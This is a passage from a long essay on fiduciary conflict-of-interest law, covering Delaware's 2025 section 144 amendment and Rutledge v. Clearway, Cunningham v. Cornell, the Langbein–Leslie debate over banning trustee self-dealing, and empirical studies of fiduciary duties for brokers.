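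In April 2024 the Delaware Supreme Court held that the *MFW* conditions apply whenever a controller stands on both sides of a deal and receives a benefit the other shareholders do not. A controller that obtained only one of the approvals could shift the burden of proof but could not escape fairness review. According to Dechert's *In Long-Awaited Match Decision, Delaware Supreme Court Expands MFW Requirements* (2024), the court also held that every member of the committee must be independent, not just a majority.

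### The 2025 amendment

The defendants in *Match Group* argued that one approval should be enough outside buyouts. Delaware adopted that rule within a year of the decision, when the governor signed Senate Bill 21 (SB 21) in March 2025.

The bill rewrote section 144. The old section dealt with whether a contract was void or voidable, as Goodwin's *Delaware Creates More Corporate Clarity* (2025) points out. Under the new one, if a transaction meets the section's conditions, a court may not use the conflict as grounds for damages against the directors, officers or controller, or for other relief such as an injunction.

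| Kind of deal | What avoided fairness review after *Match Group* | What bars relief since March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| With a director or officer, no controller involved | Informed approval by disinterested directors or by shareholders | Largely the same |
| With a controller, minority keeps its shares | Committee and minority vote | Committee or minority vote |
| Controller buys out the minority ("going private") | Committee and minority vote | Committee and minority vote |

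In all three rows a defendant without the approvals can still escape liability if the deal was fair.

The rest of the new section makes the approvals easier to get. At common law, a controller needed the votes of a majority of all the minority's shares, but now needs only a majority of the minority votes cast. Skadden's *New Day, New Rules* (2026) describes this as a significant help to companies, since many shareholders never vote. With the turnout at UOP, holders of just over 28 per cent of the minority's shares could have approved the merger under the new rule.

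Under *MFW*, the controller had to commit to the shareholder vote early. The Delaware Code requires only that the deal be conditional on the vote when the company submits it to the shareholders. A controller can therefore settle the price before agreeing to the vote. This seems to be true of buyouts as well, because the section uses the same definition of the vote for them.

The committee must have at least two members, all of whom the board has determined to be disinterested, and it must have the power to negotiate and to reject the transaction. If a judge later finds that one of them was not disinterested, the approval still stands if a majority of the disinterested members voted for it. In listed companies, courts must presume that a director is disinterested if the board has found that he meets the stock exchange's tests of independence from the company and, where relevant, from the controller.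 A shareholder can rebut this presumption only with "substantial and particularized facts". The fact that the controller nominated the director and voted for him is not enough by itself.

Some shareholders also no longer count as controllers. A shareholder with less than half the votes used to owe fiduciary duties if he had actual control of the company or of a particular transaction. Now he counts as a controller only if he has the right to choose a majority of the board, or has at least a third of the votes and managerial power that makes him as strong as a majority owner. Some lawyers argue that this definition applies only to deals that use the safe harbours. Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Statutory Safe Harbor* (2026) says the court's language in *Rutledge* suggests otherwise, but does not treat the question as settled.

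Not every change favours controllers and directors. The old section referred to approval by "the stockholders", without excluding the conflicted ones. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 8 of the Delaware Code* (2025) counts only disinterested stockholders, whose vote must be informed and uncoerced.

### Rutledge v. Clearway

Six weeks after the governor signed the bill, Thomas Rutledge, a shareholder in Clearway Energy, Inc., sued its majority owner and its former chief executive. He claimed that Clearway had overpaid the majority owner for an asset connected with a wind project in Idaho. The price was $107 million, and the deal closed at $117 million. A committee of directors had approved the deal. Clearway's board considered those directors independent, but most of the board's members had conflicts. The minority shareholders had not voted on the deal.

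Under *Match Group*, the committee's approval could at most have shifted the burden of proof to Rutledge, and a court would still have examined the price and the negotiations. Under the new section 144, the approval defeats the claim if it meets the statutory conditions. Clearway completed the deal before the amendment, but the new rules also apply to past transactions unless a lawsuit was already under way by 17 February 2025. Rutledge therefore argued that the amendment was unconstitutional.

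Rutledge argued, among other things, that Delaware's constitution gives the Court of Chancery power over breaches of fiduciary duty, and that a legislature cannot prevent the court from granting a remedy. In a 1951 case between a husband and wife, the Delaware Supreme Court had held that the constitution guarantees an "irreducible minimum" of judicial power. The judges distinguished that case because its statute had sent a whole type of claim to another court that offered a worse remedy. Rutledge could still bring his claim in Chancery, where the judge would decide whether the committee had met the conditions. They also noted that earlier statutes had limited shareholders' remedies similarly, for instance by letting companies excuse directors from damages for carelessness.

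Rutledge also argued that his claim was property, which the legislature had retroactively taken away. The court doubted this. It thought he had only expected the old law to continue, and that even if he had lost a right, the amendment was reasonably connected to a legitimate aim. All five judges upheld the statute on 27 February 2026. They decided that the legislature had the power to make this choice, not that it chose well.

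Supporters of the amendment emphasise predictability. Klehr Harrison's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Validity of Amendments to Section 144* (2026) describes it as a response to the uncertainty that followed *Match Group*, and Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds the Validity of Senate Bill 21* (2026) refers to "common-sense protections for directors". *Open for Business*, by Bell, Kristy and colleagues, connects it with "DExit", the worry that companies will leave Delaware for friendlier states.

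A company that buys components from its parent every quarter cannot sensibly hold a shareholder vote on each purchase. If it relies on a committee alone and the committee does its job, a rule that still exposes the company to a trial over each purchase may cost minority shareholders more than it saves them, because they bear part of the legal fees through their shares.

*Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Delaware General Corporation Law Section 144 Amendments*, by Neff, Gerber and colleagues, reports that opponents called the bill unconstitutional and contrary to Delaware law. The constitutional objection has failed, but Delaware cases support the other one. They hold that a controller's influence compromises both the board and the minority's vote, which was the reason for wanting two approvals. The Clearway deal had only one, from people chosen by a mostly conflicted board.

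Faruqi & Faruqi's *DExit Averted* (2026) concludes that investors will have to demand protection while a deal is being planned and rely less on suing afterwards. Small shareholders cannot do that the way a large pension fund can.

Much of the published commentary comes from firms with clients on one side. Richards, Layton & Finger's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Section 144’s Statutory Safe Harbor Procedures* (2026) praises the decision for its "welcome clarity", and the firm represented the Clearway defendants. The defenders seem right about routine dealings, but the critics have a stronger case on independence. A committee protects minority shareholders only if its members are independent of the controller, and the amendment has made that independence the hardest fact for a shareholder to contest.

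The rules for buyouts have changed less. If Signal repeated its UOP deal today, it would still need both approval from a committee able to refuse and an informed shareholder vote to avoid having to prove entire fairness. It had neither, so it would bear that burden much as it did in 1983.

### Pension plans

American pension law is worded as a ban but works more like a shifted burden. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) governs most private employers' plans. Section 406(a) forbids the people who run a plan to cause it to enter into certain transactions with a "party in interest", a category that includes the employer and firms that provide services to the plan. On its own, this rule would make it hard to run a plan, because plans need services such as record-keeping. Section 408 therefore lists exemptions. Law Week Colorado's *Unanimous US Supreme Court Sides With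 Cornell University Employees in ERISA Case* describes one that allows reasonable arrangements for office space and for legal, accounting or other necessary services, provided the plan pays no more than reasonable compensation.

In *Cunningham v. Cornell University*, the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously on 17 April 2025 that the people who run a retirement plan must raise and prove any exemption from the prohibition. HR Dive reports that current and former Cornell employees sued the university in 2017 over its arrangements with the company that kept the records of two retirement plans. The appeals court upheld the dismissal of their claim because they had not alleged facts to show that the exemption did not apply. The Supreme Court reversed that decision because the exemptions are defences, and a plaintiff need only plausibly allege the elements of the prohibition, according to SCOTUSblog's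 *Cunningham v. Cornell University*.

This allocation is practical because the university knows what it paid, what other record-keepers offered and why it chose this one, while an employee sees only a small deduction on an annual statement. If she had to allege that the fee was unreasonable before she could demand documents, she would often need those documents to write the allegation.

But almost every plan hires outside firms, so almost every plan technically engages in prohibited transactions. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Supreme Court Lowers the Bar for Pleading ERISA Prohibited-Transaction Claims* (2025) notes that the court acknowledged its reading may significantly increase the risk of meritless claims. Justice Alito, joined by two colleagues, agreed with the reading but expected "untoward practical results", because plaintiffs could reach the expensive exchange of documents by alleging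 ordinary, innocent conduct. Bloomberg Government's *Cornell Workers Score SCOTUS Revival of Retirement Plan Suit* reports that he suggested an uncommon procedure, in which the trial judge orders the plaintiff to file a reply when the defendant raises an exemption.

Delaware had moved the other way less than a month earlier. A shareholder in a listed Delaware company must now present particular facts to show that a director was not disinterested, while a pension saver can sue on the transaction alone and leave the fiduciary to justify it. The difference comes from the wording of two statutes, but it also fits Langbein's point about exit. A shareholder can sell his shares, but an employee usually has to use the record-keeper her employer chooses.

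### What makes consent informed

Disclosure removes the need to work out whether a deal was fair, provided the person it might harm knew the facts and agreed to it. The US Supreme Court established the basis for this approach for investment advisers in *SEC v. Capital Gains Research Bureau* (1963). Capital Gains sold a monthly newsletter to about 5,000 subscribers. On six occasions in 1960 it bought shares, recommended them in the newsletter as long-term investments, and sold its own at a profit when the price rose a few days later.

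The lower courts had refused to issue an order against the firm because the SEC had not shown that the firm intended to harm its subscribers or that they had lost money. The advice may have been good. The Supreme Court held that the SEC did not need to prove intent or loss, because Congress had passed the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 "to eliminate, or at least to expose" conflicts that might sway an adviser, consciously or not. The SEC could therefore obtain an order requiring the firm to disclose its trading to subscribers, and the firm would not have to prove anything about its motives.

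Disclosure suits a newsletter because a reader who learns of the practice can act on it. He can ignore the tip, wait a week for the price to settle, or cancel his subscription. Disclosure helps less when someone knows about the conflict but cannot judge the advice. Langbein gives the example of a dentist who recommends a gold crown for a thousand dollars and will profit from supplying it. The patient knows that the dentist gains, but not whether her tooth needs a crown. To find out, she would have to learn what the dentist knows about the tooth, preferably from a second dentist.

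*Weinberger* shows how far the duty to inform can go. UOP's shareholders knew that Signal was the buyer, owned half of UOP, and was offering much more than the market price. They did not know that two of UOP's directors thought Signal could profitably pay $24, or that nobody had seriously bargained for them. Knowing that a conflict exists is not enough for informed consent, which also requires knowing the facts that would affect the decision, including how the price was set.

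The person consenting must also be able to refuse. The UOP shareholders could vote no and keep their shares, though they would have remained a minority in a company Signal ran. The committee in *Kahn v. Lynch* could refuse only by exposing the shareholders to a lower hostile offer. Consent would hardly work for the Cornell plans, since an employee cannot pick a different record-keeper. Her only way to refuse might be to give up saving through the plan.

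### The house with consent

Suppose that when the trustee wants to buy the house, the older child is 20 and the younger is 15. She writes to both, offering to buy it for 300,000 and saying that a valuer considers this fair. She must also tell them that the valuer's range went up to 340,000, that nobody has advertised the house, that she may resell it, and that a neighbour has mentioned a developer. It would help if she also told them to take advice from a solicitor who does not work for her.

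The 20-year-old might still agree, perhaps because he wants the money soon. If he does agree, he normally could not complain later, even if she resold at 360,000. An American court might also ask whether the price was fair and reasonable, but 300,000 is within the range. The judge would mostly have to read the letter, which is much easier than reconstructing the sale.

The neighbour's remark is still a problem, because the children could not tell if a letter left out the developer. With consent, the question is what she knew rather than why she bought the house, and her own word may be the only evidence of what she knew.

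The 15-year-old is too young to consent, and the older child's consent may be doubtful too. If the trustee decides each term how much of his university fees the trust will pay, he may sign because he is worried about next term's fees, even if she has never threatened him or thought of doing so.

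## Why forbid deals that might have been fair?

The Massachusetts ban lets the children take the house back even if the trustee in the house example paid a fair price. The judges who settled the strict rule knew it would undo honest purchases, and accepted this because they doubted that a court could tell them from dishonest ones. Later defenders have relied more on deterrence, or on the biases of honest people. Critics of the rule would rather let the trustee try to prove that the deal was fair.

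### Courts that could not find the truth

English law had no settled ban on trustees buying trust property in 1747, when Lord Hardwicke worried that a trustee could hide a fraud. Lord Eldon did much to establish one as Lord Chancellor. In *Ex parte James* (1803) he wrote that, however honest a particular purchase might be, "no Court is equal to the examination and ascertainment of the truth" in most cases. He reasoned that trustees learn what the property is worth while managing it and can use that knowledge for themselves while the deal looks fair. He accepted that a strict rule would sometimes cost beneficiaries money.

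In *Davoue v. Fanning* (1816), Chancellor Kent adopted for New York the English rule that let a beneficiary undo a conflicted transaction "without showing actual injury". He later wrote in his *Commentaries* that the rule presumes a fraud "inaccessible to the eye of the court". An Ohio court said in 1875 that courts set these deals aside "not because there is fraud, but because there may be fraud".

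Langbein finds this reasoning dubious even on its own terms. He objects that because some trustees may successfully hide misconduct, the law refuses to examine the conduct of a trustee who has hidden nothing. But a judge cannot tell these trustees apart, because a well-hidden fraud looks the same as an honest sale. Suppose a hundred sales look clean in court, but ten are frauds nobody can expose. The judge has to uphold all hundred or undo all hundred. Her choice should depend on how much the ten cost the beneficiaries and how much the ninety are worth to them. Better trials reduce the number of hidden frauds, but the judge faces the same choice as long as some remain.

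### Taking the profit out of disloyalty

Eldon and Kent were mainly concerned with what a court could find out about a past sale. The deterrence argument is about trustees who have not yet decided whether to buy. Robert Cooter and Bradley Freedman made this argument in a 1991 article that, according to Langbein, justifies the complete ban by the need for deterrence.

Suppose a trustee can make 100 by being disloyal, and beneficiaries discover and prove it one time in four. If she only has to hand back the gain when they succeed, she keeps 100 three times out of four and breaks even the fourth time. Her expected gain is 75, or 750 if 1,000 is at stake, so she has a reason to try.

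To bring her expected gain down to zero, a court would have to take back the 100 and charge her a penalty of another 300. The ordinary remedies do not include a penalty that large. In the *Rothko* case (1977), however, New York's highest court ordered executors who had sold an estate's paintings despite a conflict of interest to pay additional "appreciation damages" as a deterrent.

The alternative is to raise the odds that the trustee has to pay. Those odds depend on whether a beneficiary notices the disloyalty and can prove it. If beneficiaries notice half of all cases and can prove half of those, the odds are one in four. Under a ban, they need to prove only that the trustee bought the property, which they can nearly always do. The odds then rise to one in two, and the trustee's expected gain falls to 50.

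The ban also makes a breach easier to notice. The children may never learn what a neighbour told the trustee about a developer, but they can look up who owns the house. If she buys it in her own name, they can almost certainly recover it. The ban helps them much less if she sells to a stranger who secretly bribes her, because nothing on the record connects her to the buyer. She might also buy through a friend, but then the friend must lie for her, and if the children find out, she can hardly claim it was an honest mistake.

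The ban therefore deters open self-dealing much better than hidden self-dealing, and some of the people who deal openly are honest and do not know the rule. The usual defense of taking profits from honest trustees to deter cheats is that a trustee can easily stay out of trouble. Langbein wrote in 1995 that a trustee has "the entire universe of investment possibilities" and need only leave the trust's assets alone. He still thinks that a trustee often loses nothing by avoiding a conflict, but he adds that the beneficiary may lose a great deal if the trustee would have been the best buyer.

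### Bias in honest people

Unlike the deterrence argument, another defence of strictness also covers a trustee who would never consider cheating. On this view, a fiduciary owes the beneficiary her judgment, and a personal interest can distort that judgment without her noticing.

Some judges recognized long ago that a conflict of interest can mislead even an honest person. In *Wormley v. Wormley*, Justice Johnson of the US Supreme Court wrote that when a trustee mixes his affairs with the trust's, "the party most likely to be imposed upon is the actor himself, if honest". In an English case, *Re Skeats's Settlement*, people who had the power to appoint "any other person" as trustee appointed themselves. Justice Kay held the appointment invalid because a man should not be judge in his own cause, and nobody is unbiased about his own fitness for a post. A judge who owns shares in a party to a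 case steps aside for the same reason, without anyone having to show that the shares would have affected her decision.

Psychological research gives this view some support. Self-interest seems to work largely through quick, automatic thinking, while attention to professional duty takes deliberate effort. People also tend to underestimate how much self-interest sways them and overestimate how much it sways others. Some studies find that people aware of this bias overcorrect, so a conscientious trustee might also make a bad decision by leaning too far against her own interests.

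Leslie (2010), in *Helping Nonprofits Police Themselves*, gives the example of Robert Crowe, a trustee of Suffolk University, which paid his lobbying firm $10,000 a month. When *Boston Globe* reporters asked him about it, he replied, "There is no conflict", and said his firm made no money on the work. Leslie, a law professor, thinks many board members who approve such contracts act in good faith and, like Crowe, often do not see the conflict.

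A court cannot work out how much a trustee's personal interest affected her decision and then correct for it. Trustees have discretion because reasonable people can disagree about the right decision. When valuers are as much as 50,000 apart on the house, there is no single correct price for a judge to compare with the trustee's.

Bias also weakens the case for relying on better trials. Document requests and cross-examination reduce the danger of concealment, but they do much less about unconscious bias, because a trustee can testify only to the reasons she is aware of. Even the records she keeps to show that the sale was fair depend on choices she made while wanting the house, such as which valuer to hire and how long to advertise, and she may sincerely believe that she chose well.

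However, the argument from bias does not justify every part of the strict rule. It explains why the trustee should not decide, but a court could deal with that by having somebody else decide. It is a weaker reason for making Boardman give up the profit on shares he bought with his own money. Bias also matters less when the trustee has little discretion. If a public auction sets the price, a trustee's wish for a bargain can still affect what she sells and when, but it has little effect on the bids. American law tolerates some bias too, since it lets trustees pay themselves reasonable fees.

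Galoob and Leib discuss the more basic question of whether loyalty in law is the same as loyalty in ordinary life. They call scholars who think it is "moralists" and their opponents "amoralists", and note that the answer affects which relationships should have fiduciary rules at all. In their own view, loyalty depends partly on how a person thinks, so outward compliance cannot guarantee it. A trustee who buys nothing from the trust but never thinks about the children would comply with the ban without being loyal in this sense.

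The ban is still useful because it removes one cause of bad judgment, but compliance doesn't show that the trustee's judgment is sound in other ways. If she has never dealt with the trust for herself, the children know that she has avoided one temptation, but not whether she favours the older child or is selling the house in a hurry because managing it bores her.

### The case for hearing the trustee

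Langbein proposes letting trustees defend conflicted deals, partly because courts and records have improved. He also argues that conflicts are common and often harmless, so a ban on them hurts beneficiaries more than its defenders admit.

One of his examples is the Uniform Health-Care Decisions Act, a model American law. It lets a spouse or other close relative decide whether to end life support for a patient who can no longer decide and has not chosen anyone to do so. The relative is often an heir and will inherit less if treatment goes on longer. The act relies on safeguards rather than disqualifying heirs, who are also likely to know best what the patient would have wanted. The patient can name someone else in advance, family members can go to court, and doctors can refuse an instruction that violates accepted standards.

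Langbein also points out that the law could stop dentists from selling unnecessary crowns by forbidding them to treat the problems they diagnose. Every patient with a bad tooth would then need two dentists, which would cost more than the unnecessary crowns. So the law permits the conflict and punishes abuse. In 1992, for example, undercover investigators found evidence that Sears car-repair centres in California and New Jersey were selling customers unnecessary repairs, and the company took a $27 million charge to settle the claims. Langbein would reserve bans for conflicts in which the incentives are perverse and abuse is very hard to detect, such as an athlete betting on her own team's games.

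To show how the strict rule can hurt beneficiaries, Langbein imagines a trust that must sell a Monet to pay taxes. The trustee sends it to auction at Sotheby's and would like to bid. If he won, the trust would receive more than anyone else was willing to pay. But the beneficiaries could later undo the purchase or claim his profit on a resale, so he does not bid, and the trust gets less. The example is hard to rebut because a trustee has almost no influence over what museums and dealers will pay. Langbein concedes that farmland auctions are different, since an executor who wants the land has little reason to look for rival bidders.

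His real cases are less clear. *In re Kilmer's Will* (1946) concerned executors in New York who had to sell a commercial property to pay estate taxes. An investor named Cohen offered more than the appraised value. One of the executors, Ely, thought the Woolworth company might pay even more. The others agreed to turn Cohen down only if Ely promised to buy the property at Cohen's price should neither buyer come through. Neither did, so Ely had to buy it. Some years later, several beneficiaries asked the court to undo the sale. The judge had no doubt that Ely had acted honestly and paid a fair price, but undid the sale because approving it might give a less reputable executor a "blueprint".

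The feared plot seems less far-fetched than Langbein suggests when he calls it wholly improbable. An executor who knew that the property would soon be worth more could use the same steps to remove an outside bidder and set his own price. But Ely's colleagues had demanded the guarantee, and it protected the estate. A court willing to look at the facts could have distinguished his case from the imagined one, so *Kilmer* still supports letting fiduciaries defend themselves.

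*In re Will of Gleeson* (1955) involved an Illinois farm that Colbrook had rented from its owner for two years. She died fifteen days before the next planting season, leaving him as trustee. He rented the land to himself for another year and said good tenants were hard to find at short notice. He had told two of the beneficiaries in advance, and the trust lost nothing, but the court made him hand over the profit on his crop.

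In Langbein's view, the decision requires a trustee to leave the land empty rather than farm it himself. That is true only if there was no other tenant and no time to get permission. A judge who allowed Colbrook's defence would need to know how hard he had looked for a tenant, and the main witness would be Colbrook, who wanted the lease himself. Still, fifteen days is very little time, and in such a case a rule that lets a trustee act in an emergency and justify it afterwards seems better than one that takes his profit regardless.

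Langbein also expects critics to worry that his reform would expose beneficiaries to legal costs. If the trustee could defend the sale of the house, the children might sue, lose and have to pay the costs. He would therefore make the trustee pay a beneficiary's reasonable legal costs if the trustee could sensibly have asked a court to approve the deal beforehand but did not.

He does not think there would be many more lawsuits. American courts used to reject wills over small mistakes in signing or witnessing, which gave disappointed relatives a reason to look for them. Some states now allow courts to excuse harmless mistakes. After Israel adopted a similar rule, a judge there reported that litigation fell because proving a technical defect no longer won the case. Beneficiaries might likewise decide not to sue over a deal if the trustee has good evidence that it was fair.

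Langbein still objected to the strict rule many years later, calling it "very harsh" while acknowledging that it exists to deter abuse (Advisor Perspectives, *John Langbein Awarded the Frankel Fiduciary Prize*, 2019). He also said that much conflicted activity happens in practice, because the person who sets up a trust can relax the rules.

Lawmakers have moved toward his position for some fiduciaries. A power of attorney lets someone (the principal) appoint an agent, often a spouse or child, to manage her property if she can no longer do so. Under Section 114(d) of the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, as quoted on JD Supra, an agent who acts carefully and in the principal's best interest is not liable "solely because the agent also benefits". The JD Supra commentator opposes this change as a watering down of the fiduciary principle.

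### The case for asking first

Melanie Leslie replied to Langbein in 2005 with *In Defense of the No Further Inquiry Rule* (William & Mary Law Review, Volume 47, Issue 2) and defended the strict rule again in her 2010 article on charities. In her example, a trustee who is an accountant hires his own firm to do the trust's tax returns at the firm's normal rates. Under the strict rule, the beneficiaries can keep the arrangement or challenge it, even if the rates are fair.

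Leslie thinks it is right to forbid such deals because trust beneficiaries can do little to protect themselves. They find it hard to monitor the trustee, and unlike shareholders, they cannot sell their interest or spread their money among many trustees. Market competition also puts little pressure on the trustee to put them first.

Langbein replies to this kind of argument that beneficiaries also have trouble monitoring a careless trustee, yet the law lets that trustee argue that she was careful. He borrows an example from Lionel Smith, who points out that drivers can easily injure someone walking over a crossing, yet the law gives that person nothing more than an ordinary negligence claim. These comparisons overlook what the wrongdoer stands to gain. A driver gains nothing by hitting a pedestrian, and a trustee who forgets to insure the house makes no profit. A disloyal trustee does profit,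 and she can expect to profit more when beneficiaries detect disloyalty less often, so the calculation that gave her an expected 75 does not apply to carelessness.

Langbein and Leslie also disagree about how far beneficiaries can depend on the lawyer who drafts the trust. Langbein thinks lawyers who regularly work with trust companies have the experience to steer clients away from bad ones, which gives the companies a reason to behave. Leslie worries that a lawyer hoping for more business from a trust company will be reluctant to offend it.

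Leslie's best argument is that the ban still allows a good deal if the trustee gets approval first. The accountant can ask the beneficiaries or a court before he hires his own firm, and he then has to explain why it is the right choice while the trust can still hire another. The requirement also helps when several trustees act together. They may not want to question a friend's contract, and a clear rule lets them insist on approval without accusing him of anything.

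For charities, which usually have no beneficiary able to sue, Leslie proposes a stricter test than market value. A charity's board would have to approve in advance any deal with one of its members and show that the terms were better than the charity could get elsewhere, perhaps by at least 20 per cent. Crowe said that his firm charged Suffolk University half of what its competitors would. Under Leslie's rule, the university would have needed evidence of that before it signed.

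Both thus favour advance approval. Langbein notes that a court asked to approve a trustee's purchase already considers whether it is in the beneficiary's best interest, and he wants courts to apply the same test afterwards. He expects professional trustees to keep seeking approval first, because they do not want to risk a lawsuit. The two disagree mainly about what should happen when a trustee has not sought it.

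Amateur trustees are the hardest case for Leslie. The friend who bought the house may never have heard of the ban, and a rule cannot deter someone who does not know about it. In a 2005 reply, Leslie cited decisions in which courts had not enforced the rule against amateurs. But those courts generally relied on exceptions within the rule, for example by deciding that the person who set up the trust had implicitly authorised the deal. Langbein cites similar decisions as evidence that judges have to stretch the facts to avoid unjust results.

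His own reform would help few amateurs, though, because it puts the burden of proof on the trustee. Someone who does not know she needs permission probably does not know she needs evidence either. An amateur who happened to have good evidence would benefit, as Ely might have.

### An illustrative model

A small model helps to show what the choice between a ban and a review depends on. It is an illustration, not taken from the legal literature, and all its numbers are invented. Imagine a large number of deals in which the fiduciary has a conflict, some good for the principal and some bad. If the law allows such deals but lets a court review them, the average value of each deal to the principal is

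V = (1 − p)(1 − f)G − p(1 − d)L − c

where

- p is the share of deals that are bad, and d is the share of those that the court catches and undoes;
- f is the share of good deals that the court wrongly strikes down;
- G is the principal's gain from a good deal, and L is the loss from a bad one;
- c is the average cost of review per deal.

The first term is the gain from good deals that pass review, and the second is the loss from bad deals that pass. A ban is worth 0 because it prevents all conflicted deals, good or bad.

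Let p = 0.3, G = 10 and c = 2, so three deals in ten are bad. Suppose that when the principal has the burden of proof, the court catches half of the bad deals and wrongly strikes down a tenth of the good ones. If the fiduciary has the burden instead, the court catches nine in ten bad deals but also strikes down three in ten good ones, because honest fiduciaries do not always have the evidence.

| Rule | d | f | V if L = 40 | V if L = 400 |
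|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burden on the principal | 0.5 | 0.1 | −1.7 | −55.7 |
| Burden on the fiduciary | 0.9 | 0.3 | +1.7 | −9.1 |
| Ban | – | – | 0 | 0 |

With a loss of 40, if the fiduciary bears the burden of proof, the good deals that pass review are worth 4.9 on average. The bad deals that pass cost 1.2 and the review costs 2, which leaves 1.7. If the principal bears the burden, the good deals that pass are worth 6.3, but the bad ones cost 6.0, so the total is negative after the cost of review. At these stakes, putting the burden on the fiduciary does better than both a ban and the ordinary rule, which puts it on the principal.

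If a bad deal costs 400, the expected loss from the few that pass a review with the burden on the fiduciary is 12. That is more than the good deals are worth, so the ban is the best of the three rules. With the other numbers unchanged, the ordinary burden is best when L, the cost of a bad deal, is below about 12, the shifted burden is best between about 12 and 97, and the ban is best above that.

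If the loss is 40 and the fiduciary bears the burden of proof, review is better than a ban as long as the court catches more than about 76 per cent of bad deals. If the loss is 400, the court must catch almost 98 per cent. So rules should become stricter as the possible loss grows, and can become looser as courts get better at finding bad deals.

Existing law partly fits this. The model trust code is lenient toward trustee banks that hold the trust's cash, where little is at stake. Delaware is stricter with controlling shareholders, whose deals the other directors are less able to check.

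The model treats the share of bad deals as fixed, although the rule affects which deals people propose. If moving the burden to the fiduciary discouraged enough bad deals to cut their share from 0.3 to 0.1, the value of review at a loss of 40 would rise from 1.7 to 3.9. The model also assumes that everybody obeys the ban, so it leaves out losses from secret breaches.

The biggest simplification is giving the ban a value of 0, which ignores advance approval. Suppose that everyone with a good deal asks a court first, that approval costs 3 each time, and that nobody dares to ask about a bad deal. The ban is then worth 0.7 × (10 − 3) = 4.9, much more than the shifted burden. If approval costs 8, the ban is worth only 1.4 and the shifted burden is slightly better. The disagreement between Langbein and Leslie also depends on the cost of approval. Colbrook's fifteen days made approval expensive,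 while the accountant could have asked by letter.

The model also assumes that undoing a bad deal repairs all the damage. A court can order a trustee to return a house, but not if she has demolished it, and she may not have the money to pay for it. When losses are irreversible, stopping a deal beforehand becomes more valuable relative to catching it afterwards.

Finally, nobody can observe d directly. A court sees only the bad deals it catches, whether it catches nine in ten or five in ten. Langbein may be right that modern courts miss few, but their records cannot show how many they miss. At a loss of 40, a guess about d would have to be far off for the ban to be the better choice. At a loss of 400, the court would need to know that it misses fewer than about one bad deal in forty to justify rejecting the ban.

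## Do these rules change how people behave?

In the model at the end of the previous section, putting the burden of proof on the fiduciary was worth more if it also discouraged people from proposing bad deals. Whether loyalty rules do this is hard to measure, because nobody keeps a register of disloyal acts. Researchers have studied what companies record, such as which products brokers sell and what a buyer pays for shares. They compare people who do the same job under different rules, or behavior before and after a rule changed.

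Most of this research is about American finance, where the records are good. It seldom covers family trusts, whose accounts are private.

### Selling annuities under a fiduciary duty

An annuity is a contract in which a saver pays an insurer now and receives income later, usually in retirement. With a variable annuity, the income depends on how the saver's chosen investments perform, and the insurer deducts expenses every year. Brokers sell most of these contracts, and insurers typically pay them higher commissions for selling more expensive ones.

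Egan, Ge and Tang (2022), in *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty*, estimated that sales of variable annuities were four times as sensitive to brokers' interests as to investors'. Roughly, an insurer could raise sales much more by increasing brokers' pay than by charging investors less. This does not prove that any particular broker was disloyal, since each may have believed in the product he recommended, as the bias argument for strict rules would predict.

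In 2016 the US Department of Labor, which oversees retirement plans, proposed a rule that would hold brokers to a fiduciary standard. Egan and colleagues found that sales of high-expense annuities then fell by 52 per cent, and that sales became more sensitive to expenses. This shift towards cheaper contracts suggests that the rule was responsible, because a general loss of interest in annuities should have reduced sales of cheap ones too. But publicity about the proposal may also have taught some savers to ask about fees. A saver who did not buy an expensive annuity may have bought a cheaper one, a different investment, or nothing, so estimating how much better off savers were requires further assumptions.

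The rule never took full effect, because a federal appeals court struck it down in 2018. It would also have let brokers keep earning commissions under certain conditions. The market therefore changed in response to the prospect of a fairly flexible duty, which suggests that it does not take an outright ban to change what fiduciaries sell. It also means that the change could have faded once the threat was gone.

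In *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice*, Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi (2025) relied on differences in law between states instead of a change over time. Federal law makes investment advisers fiduciaries, but whether brokers are fiduciaries depends largely on each state's judge-made law. Using records of individual sales of deferred annuities, which start paying out at a later date, they found that a fiduciary duty raised risk-adjusted returns by a quarter of a percentage point. If that is an annual figure, a saver who invests $100,000 and would otherwise earn 5 per cent a year would have about $13,000 more after twenty years.

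The duty also reduced entry by the firms it affected by 16 per cent. Bhattacharya and colleagues built a model of the market to find out why. A duty can raise the fixed cost of being in business, because a firm has to pay for lawyers, training and record-keeping however good its advice is. It can also raise the cost of giving bad advice in particular, because a customer who bought a poor product has a better chance of suing.

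Whether to extend the duty depends partly on which of these effects is at work. If the rule raised only fixed costs, it would mainly reduce the number of firms, and small firms with good advice might leave along with the bad ones. If it made bad advice more expensive to provide, the remaining firms would have a reason to sell better products. Bhattacharya and colleagues found that both effects mattered. In their simulations, making the duty even stricter continued to improve the quality of advice, but that forecast depends on the model because it covers rules stricter than those that produced the data.

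The comparison also assumes that states with and without the duty do not differ in other ways that affect annuity sales. Other researchers would find the numbers hard to check in full because some of the data are confidential, and the synthetic version in the public files does not reproduce the results. The journal had temporary access to part of the restricted data and ran its checks on a simplified version of the code.

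Both studies compared a fiduciary duty with something weaker and found that savers got better products when brokers faced, or expected to face, the duty. The results support having a duty of loyalty, but they do not help much in choosing between Massachusetts's ban on a trustee's purchase and Langbein's rebuttable presumption, because a broker who is a fiduciary can still take a commission and defend his advice in court.

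### Buyouts with and without fairness review

Delaware law accidentally created something closer to an experiment on the strictness of review. A controlling shareholder can buy out the minority in two ways. In a merger, he negotiates with the company's board, usually through a committee of independent directors. In a tender offer, he offers to buy shares directly from their owners, and if he reaches 90 per cent, he can force out everyone else through a short-form merger, which does not require a vote. Both methods give him full ownership of the company, while the minority shareholders receive money or shares from him in exchange for their stock.

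From 2001 the two routes had different standards of review. The Court of Chancery held in *Siliconix* that a tender offer did not have to meet the entire fairness standard unless there was coercion or poor disclosure, and a month later the state's Supreme Court exempted short-form mergers too. Mergers negotiated with the board still faced entire fairness. The *Wall Street Journal* suggested that controllers could now buy out minority investors "on the cheap". In 2002 the Court of Chancery added conditions: most of the minority had to accept the offer, the controller had to promise the same price to those who held out, and he could not threaten the committee.

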